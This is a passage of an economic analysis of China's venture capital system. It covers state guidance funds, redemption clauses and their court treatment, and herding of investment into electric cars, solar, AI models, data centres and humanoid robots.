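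A national fund that can wait 20 years may invest in a regional fund, which invests in a sub-fund with a life of perhaps seven years. The sub-fund's manager spends the first two or three years choosing companies, so a company that gets money in the third year has at most four years to produce an exit. Wang estimates that companies actually get three to five years.

The 20-year fund at the top is recent, though. Cao welcomes the 15- and 20-year terms of new funds as progress. Funds from the fundraising boom of 2014 to 2018 usually ran for five years, plus a two-year extension, so there was little long-term money to pass down. A fund that opened in 2016 on those terms was due to close in 2023, just as mainland listings slowed. Three Han Kun lawyers, Han Yang, Ran Lu and Wu Hongbin (2024), wrote in a review of criminal risks in the industry that many funds had already outlived even their extensions.

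Many funds needed to sell their investments at about the same time. Between the end of 2014 and the end of 2024, the number of registered venture funds grew from 692 to 25,133, and the money they managed from 139 billion yuan to 3.37 trillion.

Local officials also face a deadline, because they typically change department or city every three to five years and their promotion depends partly on what they can show by then. A new plant with 300 workers is therefore worth much more to an official who leaves in year four than a robot company that may become profitable in year nine.

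Reinvestment requirements contractually oblige the manager to act on this preference within the few years when the fund is still investing. If the city has no suitable robot company, the manager may persuade one from Shenzhen to open a subsidiary there. The company then spends money and management time on a building it might not have chosen, and Wang reports that firms often put off longer-term work to meet such targets.

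These demands become harder to satisfy as private money leaves. If investors who supply a share *s* of a fund each require it to invest *m* times their contribution in their own locality, the fund must place *s* × *m* of its capital in those places. At a multiple of 1.5, the requirements take up the whole fund when such investors supply two-thirds of it. Above that level, the manager can comply only if a city accepts a lower multiple or counts money that other investors put into the same company. Not every state investor has a reinvestment requirement, but managers have far less room when the state supplies 82% of new money than when it supplies 40%.

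Private fund managers are in a hurry to exit because they owe cash to their own investors and will struggle to raise another fund if they have returned little. Reuters reported in *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* that this pressure led funds to demand their money back even when doing so might ruin the company.

State investors could in principle wait longer, but their officials fear being blamed for losing public assets. Cao writes that auditors readily treat a failed technology investment as such a loss, and that the rules on acceptable failure are unclear. Officials have therefore made it customary to protect themselves with a redemption clause. Auditors also examine private managers who have taken state money. A manager who invests without a redemption clause may have to explain why, if investors in the previous round obtained one.

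### What a redemption clause does

Suppose a fund pays 100 million yuan for shares in a start-up. The contract sets a deadline of five years for a stock market listing and simple interest of 8% a year, close to the average of 8.03% in Han Kun's 2025 deals. The company misses the deadline. The fund can now demand

100 million × (1 + 0.08 × 5) = 140 million yuan.

The fund would have kept the full 500 million if the company had listed and the stake had been worth that much, but if the stake is now worth 10 million, the fund asks for 140 million. Its investment works like shares when the company succeeds and like a loan when it does not, provided somebody can repay it.

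Chinese investors call such contracts *dui du*, or betting agreements. They grew out of a milder arrangement in which a founder who missed a target gave the investor extra shares, to correct a price that had turned out too high. Cao's firm has tried several times to use this instead of a buyback and found it close to impossible, because every earlier round has to be recalculated and every shareholder has to agree. One company had gone from two shareholders to more than twenty. The negotiations can take up one or two years of a seven-year fund.

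A clause like this makes it unclear whether the fund has bought shares or made a loan. According to Xu and Zhao (2026), also of Han Kun, judges at the Supreme People's Court have treated an investor as a shareholder if it wanted to own part of the company and help run it, and as a lender if it wanted only a fixed return and took no part in management. A venture fund that hopes for a large gain and has some say in the company would normally count as a shareholder under this test, even though the clause would pay it like a lender after a failure.

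### How common the clauses are, and who has to pay

Wang writes that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause. That figure goes back at least to an estimate by Lifeng Partners, a Shanghai law firm, which the Financial Times cited. Caixin has put the share at 90%. Han Kun's count for 2025 is 79.72%, its lowest in nine years. It covers only deals Han Kun worked on, but a count of contracts is better evidence than an estimate for the whole market. Among those deals, the clause appeared in 86.52% of those structured onshore and 66.20% of those structured offshore.

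Han Kun gives several possible reasons for the decline. More of its deals are now at a very early stage, when investors often leave strict terms for a later round. Founders have also seen what happened to others and bargain harder. And more deals are in companies based in the United States, where venture investors rarely use such clauses.

Within a single company, terms may well get tighter with every round, as Cao describes, with interest rising from 8% to 10% or the listing deadline shortening from five years to three. Across companies, however, the average simple interest rate in Han Kun's data fell from 9.73% in 2017 to 8.03% in 2025. Listing deadlines of three to five years also became less common, and 41% of the deadlines in 2025 were longer than five years, mostly in early rounds. Wang's three-to-five-year horizon therefore fits later-stage companies better than new ones.

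Terms for founders did become harsher. In 2025 the company alone was liable in only 16.57% of deals with a buyback clause, markedly less than in earlier years. Han Kun's breakdown implies that founders were liable in at least some circumstances in about 81% of those deals, or 65% of all deals. Wang says founders are liable "roughly two-thirds of the time", which matches the second figure but is too low if it refers only to deals with a clause.

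Most of the contracts signed in 2025 that made founders liable limited the amount, at least in some situations, to their shares in the company or the value of those shares. A founder with that protection can lose the company but should keep their home and personal savings. Many of the disputes now in court concern older contracts, which may not have the same limits.

Foreign investors used to be less likely to hold founders liable for redemptions. Zhen Liu of the American law firm Gunderson Dettmer said in *Head of China Practice, Zhen Liu, Interviewed by Mergermarket* that 99% of the offshore deals Liu had handled put no such liability on founders, although a few dollar investors had recently begun to ask for it. By 2025, founders carried some liability in nearly two-thirds of Han Kun's offshore deals that had a redemption clause. The two firms' clients may differ, but it looks as if terms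 once typical of mainland deals have spread to offshore ones.

Investors pursue founders largely because Chinese law makes it hard to get the money from the company. A company that buys back its own shares spends cash that its creditors might need, so it must first formally reduce its capital, which requires notifying creditors. Under the company law in force since July 2024, a limited liability company also needs the consent of all shareholders to reduce one investor's stake alone, and the founder, who is normally a shareholder, can refuse. ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals* traces the courts' approach to the Haifu case, after which they generally upheld redemption clauses against founders but were more cautious about those against companies.

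In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court published a draft interpretation of the company law that would sharpen this difference. Under the draft, an investor could not force the company to pay unless it had reduced its capital or distributed profits as the law requires (Han Kun 2025). The investor could not get around this rule by writing in a penalty for failing to reduce capital. A third party who had guaranteed the buyback would still have to pay. In *优化对赌协议的司法规制*, a Caixin commentary from June 2026, Fu Weigang was still urging the court to use the revision to correct faults in the rules.

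According to Chen and Gao (2025) in *Venture Capital 2025*, a founder who loses in court and cannot pay can face asset seizures, nationwide travel restrictions and entry on a credit blacklist, which together can make it impossible to start another company. China has no national law that lets individuals declare bankruptcy and have their debts cancelled, so the debt may last for life.

Wang Ronghui, founder of the childcare chain Neuroo Education, told the Financial Times that investors had promised never to enforce their clauses, and that nobody was enforcing them in 2017 and 2018. The chain ran into trouble during the pandemic, and Wang now owes investors millions of dollars.

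### The six-month guidance

The Supreme People's Court guidance on buyback rights is narrower than Wang's claim that investors must use them within six months of a missed target. *Carpe Diem! Redemption Right to Expire in 6 Months?* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) describes the guidance, an answer from one of the court's judges to a judge in Shanghai, which the court's newspaper printed on 29 August 2024. If the contract sets a period for demanding a buyback, courts should respect it. If it sets none, the investor should act within a reasonable period, which the judge suggested should not exceed six months. Two other Han Kun lawyers, Zhang Yaxing and Liu Kun (2024), point out that the investor only has to make the demand within that time. The ordinary limitation period for going to court starts the day after the demand.

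The answer was meant to settle a disagreement between courts. Zhong Lun (2025) found that Shanghai courts tended to treat the right as an option that lapses if the investor does not use it, while Beijing courts had more often treated it as an ordinary debt claim. A judge's choice between these views could decide claims worth millions. *权利之界，行权之限* (Gu Jia, He Chunyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over more than 200 million yuan in which the investor waited two and a half years to ask for the money. The parties settled, and the company bought the shares for an employee ownership plan.

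The judge's answer was not binding law. The law firm Guantao described it in *最高院股权回购行权期限答疑意见解读与应对* as material for study and reference within the courts, but still expected it to set off a wave of claims. Investors often prefer to look for a buyer or help the company recover, and either can take much longer than six months. After the answer, a fund with no agreed period in its contract risked losing its buyback right by waiting.

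The 2025 draft interpretation would soften the guidance by keeping the reasonable period but dropping the six-month figure. If the contract sets no period, the reasonable period would start when the shareholder who owes the buyback asks the investor to decide. An investor could therefore wait until the founder asked, though a nervous founder might ask early.

### Why one claim brings others

Suppose two funds each put 100 million yuan into the same start-up on the same day. Each is now owed 140 million, but the company and its founder can raise only 160 million together. If both funds wait, the company keeps working on its product, and each fund expects to get 150 million eventually. If only one claims, it collects its 140 million and leaves 20 million for the other. If both claim, they get 80 million each and the company closes.

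| What Fund A receives | Fund B waits | Fund B claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A waits | 150 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| Fund A claims | 140 million yuan | 80 million yuan |

Both funds do best if both wait. But if Fund A thinks there is a chance *p* that Fund B will claim, waiting is worth 150 − 130*p* on average and claiming is worth 140 − 60*p*, so claiming is better once *p* exceeds one in seven. A rumour that Fund B has hired a lawyer could be enough. Fund B is making the same calculation about Fund A, so either fund may claim because it fears the other will, much as depositors run on a sound bank.

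Companies usually have investors from several rounds, and each round's listing deadline tends to run from the day its money arrived. An investor from 2019 with a five-year deadline can demand a buyback in 2024, while one from 2021 has to wait until 2026. By then, the company's cash may have gone to the earlier investor. To prevent this, some contracts allow an investor to demand a buyback as soon as any other investor does. Han Kun found this term in a third of its 2025 deals that had a redemption clause. Under this term, a company facing one claim of 140 million yuan may suddenly face several.

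Another solution is to move the earlier investors' deadlines back. All the earlier investors agreed to this in 41% of the deals with the cross-claim term, and none did in a third of them. Investors can evidently coordinate when a new round gives them a reason to negotiate. Coordinating must be much harder when no new money is coming in, which is when companies usually miss their deadlines.

### What investors get back

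In the preface to Han Kun's *汉坤股权回购纠纷实务指引* (2025), a guide to buyback disputes, Liu Dong and Liu Jing recall that buybacks still seemed remote to many people in 2023 but were among the most discussed subjects in the market by 2024. Lifeng estimated that about 14,000 start-ups were at risk of redemption claims, involving as much as 8.6 trillion yuan. That is more than twice what all registered venture funds managed at the end of 2024, so it must include a good deal of other private equity and is best read as an upper limit.

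State investors were among those that went to court. Caixin Global's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024) reports that Shenzhen Capital Group, a large venture firm backed by the local government, had advertised for lawyers to handle many cases, most of them about buybacks. In Lifeng's study of court decisions, cited in the same article, investors won more than 82% of the disputes but recovered all their money in only 4.62%.

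These are the worst cases, since a company that can pay has good reason to settle before a judgment. Zero2IPO counted 5,211 exits in 2025, and 25.3% of them, or about 1,300, were buybacks. So the clauses return money to some funds, although the count does not show whether they got the full price. When a company has nothing left, the founder may lose everything, and the fund's investors, including the city, still bear most of the loss.

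Even when full repayment is unlikely, a lawsuit may recover enough to justify the legal fees, and a fund near the end of its life has few alternatives. State investors probably have a further reason to sue. An official who has won a court judgment can show auditors that the money was lost despite every effort to recover it, while one who gave a founder two more years can defend that decision only with their own assessment of the technology.

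Cao objects to blaming the state for the whole problem and thinks state investors passed on pressures they did not create. This is not a neutral view, because Cao's firm grew out of a state research institute, but there is evidence for it. According to the Financial Times, nearly all deals in China's boom years had redemption clauses, and dollar investors also use them. But after 2023, companies could no longer list and funds had reached the end of their terms. This weakens Wang's claim that the structure of government money, not investor sentiment, drives the rush to exit. Short private funds and a stock market closed to new listings would have produced much of that rush anyway. The state made matters worse by punishing officials for losses and by becoming almost the only source of new money.

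On 5 June 2026 the State Council promised regulations on private funds' betting agreements, though a week later the Securities Times (2026) noted that no details had appeared. The State Council document also targets loans disguised as equity investments, according to the rating agency Dagong in *从扩规模到提质量* (2026). Shanghai's state-asset regulator addressed officials' fear of blame more directly. Its April 2026 guidance on private equity funds works alongside trial rules that excuse state fund managers from liability for losses if they have done their jobs diligently.

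## Crowding into favoured industries: from electric cars to AI models and robots, 2009 to 2025

By 2024 the state supplied most of the new money in Chinese venture funds, so fund managers raising money that year had good reason to invest in the industries it favoured. Wang calls the result institutionalised herding. The central government names a priority industry, local governments rewrite the mandates of their guidance funds, private investors move their money, and founders start companies to receive it. Solar panels and electric cars had already drawn crowds of companies this way, and Wang thinks AI models, data centres and humanoid robots followed.

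### From a phrase in a plan to a crowded industry

The process often starts with a phrase such as "strategic emerging industries" or "new quality productive forces" in a five-year plan or the published summary of a leadership meeting. According to Wang, investors use such phrases to filter new investments, which gives a company in a named industry an advantage before they read its accounts.

Local officials follow the centre partly because it helps their careers. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million Chinese government documents. They found that officials who pioneered new policies were more likely to be promoted before 2013, but that promotion later went to those who most actively carried out central policies. The top-down share of local policies rose by 40%, and local copying of details from central documents more than doubled.

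The way cities chose industries also changed in 2013. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies from 2000 to 2022. Before 2013, Beijing's choice of industries was a weak predictor of which ones a city would support, but afterwards the two were correlated. This does not prove that cities were following orders, because central and city officials may sometimes have been reacting to the same new technology. But cities followed higher governments more closely when their leaders had just taken office, had few personal ties to senior officials or faced more rivals for promotion, as one would expect if career concerns influenced their choices.

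Cities also compete to attract whole supply chains and imitate neighbours that seem to have succeeded, according to Fang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues found that 82% of the policies local governments pursued over two decades had begun as local initiatives. A mayor who transfers to another city tends to support some of the same industries there.

Founders have good reasons to follow the government into favoured industries. Fang and colleagues found that companies in supported industries received about 6% more in subsidies, had effective tax rates about five percentage points lower, and were more likely to have long-term loans. More new companies then entered those industries, although the effect on productivity was mixed.

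Private funds may follow government funds into an industry for the permits, contracts or further funding that state backing can bring. Beraja and colleagues found that four of the five industries where government funds were most active were also among private funds' top five. State investors' contracts also encourage managers to crowd into the same industries. Fortune (2024), summarising a Financial Times report, described state funds asking managers to guarantee returns, which pushed the managers towards low-risk deals or Beijing's established priorities.

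A made-up example shows how these sensible choices can add up to waste. Suppose 40 cities are each deciding whether to back humanoid robots. The market has room for four profitable makers, each worth 10 billion yuan to its home city, and nobody knows which cities will get them. If *n* cities enter, each can expect 40/*n* billion yuan. Spending the same money on a local speciality, such as food machinery, would bring a guaranteed 2 billion yuan.

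With ten cities in, an eleventh can still expect 3.6 billion yuan, so it enters. Cities stop entering when there are 20, because each can then expect only 2 billion from robots. Together they gain 40 billion from robots but give up 40 billion from food machinery, so the country is no better off. If only four had entered, it would have gained 32 billion. If mayors also get credit for following a national priority, and value that credit as much as another half a billion yuan for the city, cities keep entering until there are 26, and the country loses 12 billion.

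The example leaves out the benefits that crowding might bring, such as lower costs or cheaper robots for buyers. Wang's defence of the system depends on those benefits being large.

Fang and colleagues ranked cities by when they first supported each industry. Late cities attracted less new capital than early ones, and their companies gained less revenue and profit or even lost some. Late cities were also less likely to choose industries in which they already had an advantage, and relied more on simple tools such as cash subsidies and cheap land. Luo and colleagues similarly found that industrial policies promoted from above suited local supply chains less well and did less for output, patents and exports. In their study, central direction had the benefit of helping good ideas spread, because officials who compete for promotion are reluctant to adopt a rival's idea unless Beijing endorses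 it. By their rough calculation, the harm from the poor fit outweighed this benefit.

### Electric cars

Electric cars are Wang's main precedent for AI. ITIF (2024), an American technology policy think tank, puts Chinese subsidies to the industry at more than $230 billion from 2009 to 2023, mostly as buyer rebates and sales tax exemptions. According to Wang, about 500 electric car ventures started between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and production licences that were easy to get locally. The government began to phase out subsidies in 2020, competition intensified, and roughly 400 of the ventures closed.

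The survivors had cut their costs so far in the domestic price war that they could undercut foreign rivals. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, compared with Tesla's 1.64 million, and its exports passed a million vehicles for the first time. Wang cites analysts who expect the shakeout to continue, with only 15 of the 129 remaining Chinese electric and hybrid brands financially viable by 2030.

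BYD's success does not show that China needed the 500 ventures, though, because BYD was not one of them. It was already a successful maker of batteries for consumer products when it entered the car industry in 2003, according to *How China Beat the US in Electric Vehicle Manufacturing* in Issues in Science and Technology. State research programmes had also been narrowing Japan's lead in batteries since 2000. The later entrants may still have helped BYD by giving suppliers more customers and forcing everyone to cut prices. Xing, Liu and Zhang credit both competition and government policy, along with the dense network of domestic suppliers that grew up around the industry.

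The best evidence on how subsidies lowered costs comes from batteries. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses data on electric car models and their battery suppliers in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Because battery costs are usually secret, the paper estimates them from car prices, using a model of how buyers choose cars and companies set prices. It then compares battery makers that had gained experience through sudden policy changes with makers that had not.

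Each time a supplier doubled the total number of batteries it had ever made, its costs fell by 9.2%. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the study, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs to this learning and 34% to technical progress across the industry. Learning also made subsidies more effective, because the extra sales gave suppliers experience, which lowered prices and raised sales further. In the model, subsidies alone would have added 0.83 million electric car sales worldwide and learning alone 2.83 million. Together they added 6.06 million, about two-thirds more than the sum of the two.

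This supports subsidising demand more than it supports crowding. A company that has made eight times as many batteries as its rival has doubled its total output three more times, so learning alone would put its costs at 0.908³, or about 75%, of the rival's. If eight companies share the same production equally, each misses much of that saving, unless they learn from each other.

China also limited competition in battery making. From 2016 it gave purchase subsidies only to cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, which helped BYD and CATL grow quickly. Chinese buyers paid more for their cars, and other countries lost an estimated $7.64 billion, because production moved away from Japanese and South Korean battery makers that were more efficient at the time. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the rule would have made China worse off if it had started five years later.

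Subsidies also seem to have encouraged new technology. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found in *Industrial Policies and Innovation* that a 10% increase in the financial incentives that carmakers and battery makers received was associated with about 4% more innovation in electric vehicles.

Most of this money was paid as rebates when somebody bought a car, so a company with no customers got none. The state's guidance funds for AI invest in start-ups before they have customers, and often before they have a product. The car industry's record is therefore weaker evidence for guidance funds than Wang's comparison suggests.

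### Solar panels and the cost to the whole economy

Solar subsidies came largely from cities, which makes them a closer match for local AI funds. In *Ray of Hope?* (2025), Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues read Chinese solar regulations by hand and found 78 city subsidies that stated an amount. They followed 358 cities and 1,718 solar companies from 2004 to 2020. They measured how far the 43 cities that adopted subsidies diverged from a comparison group built from cities that had been on a similar path beforehand but never adopted them.

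Patenting rose by 64% in the cities with subsidies. Revenue, production capacity, exports and the number of companies also rose sharply, and all these gains lasted. Subsidies for production and innovation did more for the local industry than subsidies for installing panels.

The subsidies could have helped one city at its neighbour's expense if companies had moved to collect them. To check, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of the national solar industry in which cities could take business from each other and learn from each other. They estimate that the subsidies explain about half of the fall in solar prices and brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits for every dollar spent, excluding environmental gains. They also estimate that innovation subsidies were the best value, which suggests China could have had the same benefits for less money.

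This is the strongest evidence for Wang's view that a policy can be good for the country even if many companies fail. The benefits came largely through cheaper energy and higher exports, so electricity users could gain even where a panel maker's investors lost everything. But only 12% of cities adopted a subsidy that the researchers counted. The average gain in those cities is a poor guide to what a city would gain by copying the policy after many others had, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest that it would gain much less.

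In a shorter VoxChina account, also titled *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) warn that solar's success may not carry over to every industry, because solar was young and had more room to improve through learning than a mature industry such as shipbuilding. AI is young too, so on that point the comparison with solar supports Wang's argument.

Studies of solar panels and batteries cover industries in which China succeeded, but an estimate of the overall cost of industrial policy has to include the failures. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), tries to provide one using listed companies' financial reports and China's land registry. It puts the cost to the state at 4.4% of GDP in 2023: 2.0% in cash subsidies, 1.5% in tax benefits, 0.5% in cheap land and 0.4% in cheap credit. The estimate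 does not include the shares that guidance funds buy.

The economists then used a model to estimate how much these policies misallocated labour and capital. Subsidies tended to make companies produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers made them produce too little. They estimated that together the policies lowered productivity across the economy by about 1.2%. In a column that NewsDay reprinted as *The hidden costs of China’s industrial policy*, they say one source of waste is local governments competing to subsidise the same national priorities.

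The IMF and solar results can both be right, because a state that backs many industries can do very well in a few and still lose overall. The 1.2% is also an estimate of misallocation, so it leaves out the benefits of new technology. Neither study can show whether AI will be one of the successes.

### The Hundred Model War

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies hurried to build their own large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. By mid-2023 China had at least 130, about 40% of the world's total, according to Wang. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had models, as did start-ups such as Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and MiniMax. Dozens of smaller companies released products that were hard to tell apart. The Chinese press called it the Hundred Model War (*bai mo da zhan*).

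Wang treats the rush into AI models as an example of capital crowding into what the state had signalled, but the timing points more to ChatGPT. The government had made AI a national priority in 2017, and the rush came more than five years later, straight after an American company launched ChatGPT. A new technology can cause such a rush by itself. *AI as “Co-founder”* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divided China into small areas and compared those that had many people with AI skills before ChatGPT with those that had few. After the launch, the areas with more skills saw a surge of new companies. The increase came entirely from small companies and accounted for 6% of new companies nationwide. Many of these presumably used AI in some other business rather than trying to build a model.

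The state does not seem to have paid for most of the models either. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, which draws on the government's registry of models, finds that private companies have dominated development since 2023, with state telecommunications companies and laboratories in a secondary role. Venture funding for Chinese AI companies fell by 70% in 2023, according to figures from the data firm CB Insights cited in *Nearly 80,000 Chinese AI-related Firms Disappear Since ChatGPT Launch* (Sun, 2024). The large technology companies probably paid for models out of their own profits.

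The companies soon began to undercut each other, which Wang reports cut the price of using a model by more than 90%. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because running a model of a given quality was becoming cheaper everywhere. Usage also grew. In the first half of 2025, models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (the fragments of text in which usage is measured), nearly five times as many as in all of 2024.

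Cheap models helped users but hurt the companies selling them. Several start-ups had to raise money at lower valuations, change their business or close. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, complained that many companies were "reinventing the wheel" and wasting computing power on more than 200 models that hardly anyone used. Li stood to gain if rivals left, but few people in the industry seem to have disagreed with him. Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Baichuan, had predicted in 2023 that no more than five companies would remain in the top tier.

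The shakeout reduced the number of serious contenders, but the number of models kept rising as others registered theirs. In January 2026, the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the capital had over 200 registered models, or 30% of the national total, which implies roughly 670 across China.

Investors also crowded into AI startups without a government document to prompt them. In 2025, several leading investors told TMTPost Venture Capital, part of a Chinese business news outlet, that everyone was chasing the same group of fewer than 200 founders, all from the world's top AI companies. One developer it interviewed had a product that had gained tens of thousands of users in a month but fewer than ten paying subscribers. Startup valuations rose again after the success of the Chinese model maker DeepSeek. Shi Yaqiong of Jinqiu Capital told AFP, in a January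 2026 report carried by SpaceDaily, that projects that would have started at valuations of $10–20 million in 2024 expected $20–40 million in 2025.

### What the 80,000 closures were

People who think Chinese AI is a bubble often point to the roughly 80,000 AI companies that, in Wang's words, "dissolved or deregistered in the past two years". The number appears to date from August 2024, two years before Wang's article. TMTPost compiled it, and Sun reported it there. TrendForce's *AI Bubble in China?* (2024) gives the exact figure as 78,612 AI-related companies that registered between 30 November 2022 and 29 July 2024 and were deregistered or in "abnormal" status by the end of that period.

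So the count leaves out companies founded before ChatGPT's release and anything that happened after July 2024. It also includes some companies that had not closed, because a company can be labelled abnormal for reasons such as failing to file its annual report.

The 78,612 were 8.9% of the 878,000 AI-related companies that registered in those twenty months, which does not suggest that AI companies were closing unusually fast. Sun quotes the economist Ren Zeping as saying that small and medium-sized Chinese companies last three to five years on average. If companies lasted five years on average and had a constant chance of closing, about 15% of a group that registered evenly over twenty months would be gone by the end. The comparison is rough because new companies may take a while to fail or to complete the paperwork. A separate count gives a similar figure. Digital Watch's *China sees surge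 in new AI companies* reports that about 419,000 of the 467,000 AI firms that registered in 2023 were still active the following year, so about 10% had gone.

Hardly any of these companies can have been AI developers in the usual sense. The register, in which companies describe themselves, listed 1.8 million AI-related businesses in August 2024. Tong (2026) reports in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, counted only 6,003 AI companies in September 2025.

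| What the figure counts | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related companies in operation | 1.8 million | August 2024 | Sun |
| New AI-related companies | 878,000 | November 2022 to July 2024 | TrendForce |
| Those of the new companies deregistered or in abnormal status | 78,612 | By July 2024 | TrendForce |
| AI-related closures, companies of any age | Over 200,000 | Three years to August 2024 | Sun |
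| AI companies by the state institute's count | 6,003 | September 2025 | Tong |

The number of closures in the two years before Wang wrote may well have been higher than 80,000, since more than 200,000 AI-related companies of all ages had closed in the three years to August 2024. But the closed companies in this register are often tiny firms that no venture fund ever backed. The number of closures is therefore poor evidence either of a bubble or of industrial policy eliminating weak companies.

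### Data centres and humanoid robots

Data centres fit Wang's mechanism better than models do. The national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan was supposed to send computing-heavy work to western provinces, where electricity is cheaper. Instead, Wang writes, companies and local governments across the country proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many finished centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects.

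Wang does not give an average for all centres, so total waste is hard to judge. Low use is a severe problem for an individual owner because most of the cost of a data centre is in the buildings and chips, which the owner has to pay for whether or not anyone uses them. At 25% of capacity, the owner must recover that cost from a third as many hours of computing as at 75%.

Idle data centres also lack the main benefit that economists found in batteries and solar panels, which is that manufacturers learn by producing them. A company learns very little from owning unused chips, and the chips lose value as better ones appear. Excess capacity can still lower the price of computing for AI companies, but this helps only if the chips are good enough and the data centre is somewhere its customers can use it.

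Humanoid robots are the clearest case of the state setting off a rush. In November 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines describing them as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon published their own plans and set up dedicated funds. Within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Chinese companies in embodied intelligence as a whole raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025, an average of about 82 million yuan per round.

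Companies also had reasons beyond the guidelines to enter robotics. Progress in AI had made robots more promising everywhere, and China had plenty of suppliers and engineers who could build them. TMTPost found a similar rush into AI hardware such as smart glasses and wearables. Excluding embodied intelligence, 312 new companies registered in the first half of 2025, 73% more than a year before. But local plans and funds for humanoids came so soon after the ministry's guidelines that the state must have strongly influenced the timing.

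By the end of 2025 officials were trying to slow the investment they had encouraged. The National Development and Reform Commission told local governments to act "according to local conditions" and avoid duplicating each other's investments, and it made approval for new data centres harder to get. But a city government that already had a robot fund and a half-built factory had little reason to stop while others kept investing.

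### The campaign against involution

This kind of competition, in which companies or people compete ever harder while everyone's returns shrink, is called *neijuan*, or involution, in Chinese. Wang traces the idea to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who wrote in 1963 about Javanese farms that absorbed more and more labour without producing more per person. The historian Philip Huang applied it to rural China in 1990. *Neijuan* became an everyday word in 2020, after the anthropologist Xiang Biao gave an interview describing a contest that people can neither win nor leave. Officials now use it for price wars and overcapacity in industries from solar panels to food delivery.

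The Politburo has made fighting involution official policy, and Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. Industries have signed pledges of self-discipline, the government has drafted changes to the Pricing Law that would ban sales below cost, and officials have arranged a few mergers. Wang sees no meaningful results so far and attributes this to the benefits of overcapacity, which ruins investors but makes technology cheap. Cheap technology helps the government spread AI through the rest of the economy and pushes companies to look for customers abroad. Whether AI companies will export on the same scale as electric carmakers is still uncertain.

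*China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, which the research firm Rhodium Group prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce, supports part of this explanation. Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) find that Beijing keeps supporting industries with too much capacity and presses companies to upgrade their technology and lower their costs instead of closing factories. Beijing has also done little to raise household spending, which would give the factories more customers. The Chamber's members compete with Chinese companies and have reason to stress the harm, but the report also describes harm to China itself, including falling profits and weaker private investment.

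Local governments have their own reasons to keep companies open. A city that lets its robot maker close loses jobs and tax revenue, while robot makers in other cities gain from having one fewer competitor, so each city would rather another city's company closed first. Fang and colleagues found that cities whose industrial policies resembled their neighbours' also did more of their trade within their own borders. The researchers interpret this as a sign of local protectionism. A company with a protected home market can survive a price war for longer.

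Restrictions also tend to come late. Fang and colleagues found that governments often restricted industries where companies had already been receiving generous subsidies and loans. By then the factories exist, and closing them means somebody has to accept a loss. With electric cars, the state could let buyers' rebates expire and leave the weaker companies to fail. With AI, the state often owns shares in the companies through its guidance funds, so their failures reduce the value of its own investments.

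Boullenois and colleagues report that Beijing has begun cutting redundant local subsidies and merging guidance funds so that local spending follows national goals more closely. This should reduce the number of cities subsidising the same kind of factory. It could also lead the remaining funds to make similar investments, which would leave them all exposed if Beijing picks the wrong industry.

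## New national funds and the attempt to lengthen horizons, 2025

Two months after the Politburo called for patient capital in April 2024, officials at a State Council briefing said they would look for it first in state funds, by changing how they assess the funds' managers and when they excuse them for losses. They would also encourage insurers to invest more in venture funds, according to the Zhengzhou city government's summary of the briefing. In 2025 the central government set up two large national funds that could invest in young AI companies, and it began to rewrite the rules for the thousands of existing guidance funds.

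### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

The National AI Industry Investment Fund won approval on 17 January 2025, with 60.06 billion yuan of registered capital. Wang names the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance as its founders. The money came through two other bodies, which The Standard, in *60b yuan AI giant up and running*, identifies as the third phase of the Big Fund and Guozhitou, a private equity firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager. Guozhitou also manages the fund.

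Managers usually put in only a small part of a fund's capital, so the Big Fund probably supplied nearly all of the 60 billion. Adding the two funds together to estimate state money for AI therefore counts most of the 60 billion twice. If the AI fund loses money, the finance ministry, the state banks and the Big Fund's other state shareholders bear the loss.

Wang presents the fund as part of a response to American pressure, because it appeared days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. But a fund of this size must take much longer than a few days to arrange, so the new controls are very unlikely to have caused it, though earlier ones may have.

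The fund can invest in computing power, data, algorithms, applications and embodied intelligence, according to Benzinga, which cites the South China Morning Post. That covers almost any AI company. The fund is supposed to favour early projects, but there is little public evidence of what it has bought. Fundable, a database of start-up investors, lists only one investment, which the fund led, in the robot maker Deep Robotics. Such databases miss deals, so the fund may have made others.

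### The national venture capital guidance fund

The second fund is larger and has a more complicated structure. The National Development and Reform Commission and the finance ministry launched the national venture capital guidance fund on 26 December 2025, with 100 billion yuan from the central government. A national company holds the money and invests it in three regional funds, which invest in sub-funds and directly in companies. At least 80% of each regional fund's investment must go through sub-funds, according to the Securities Times article *创投引导基金增资 3家险资机构“尝鲜”* (Liu Jingyuan, 2026).

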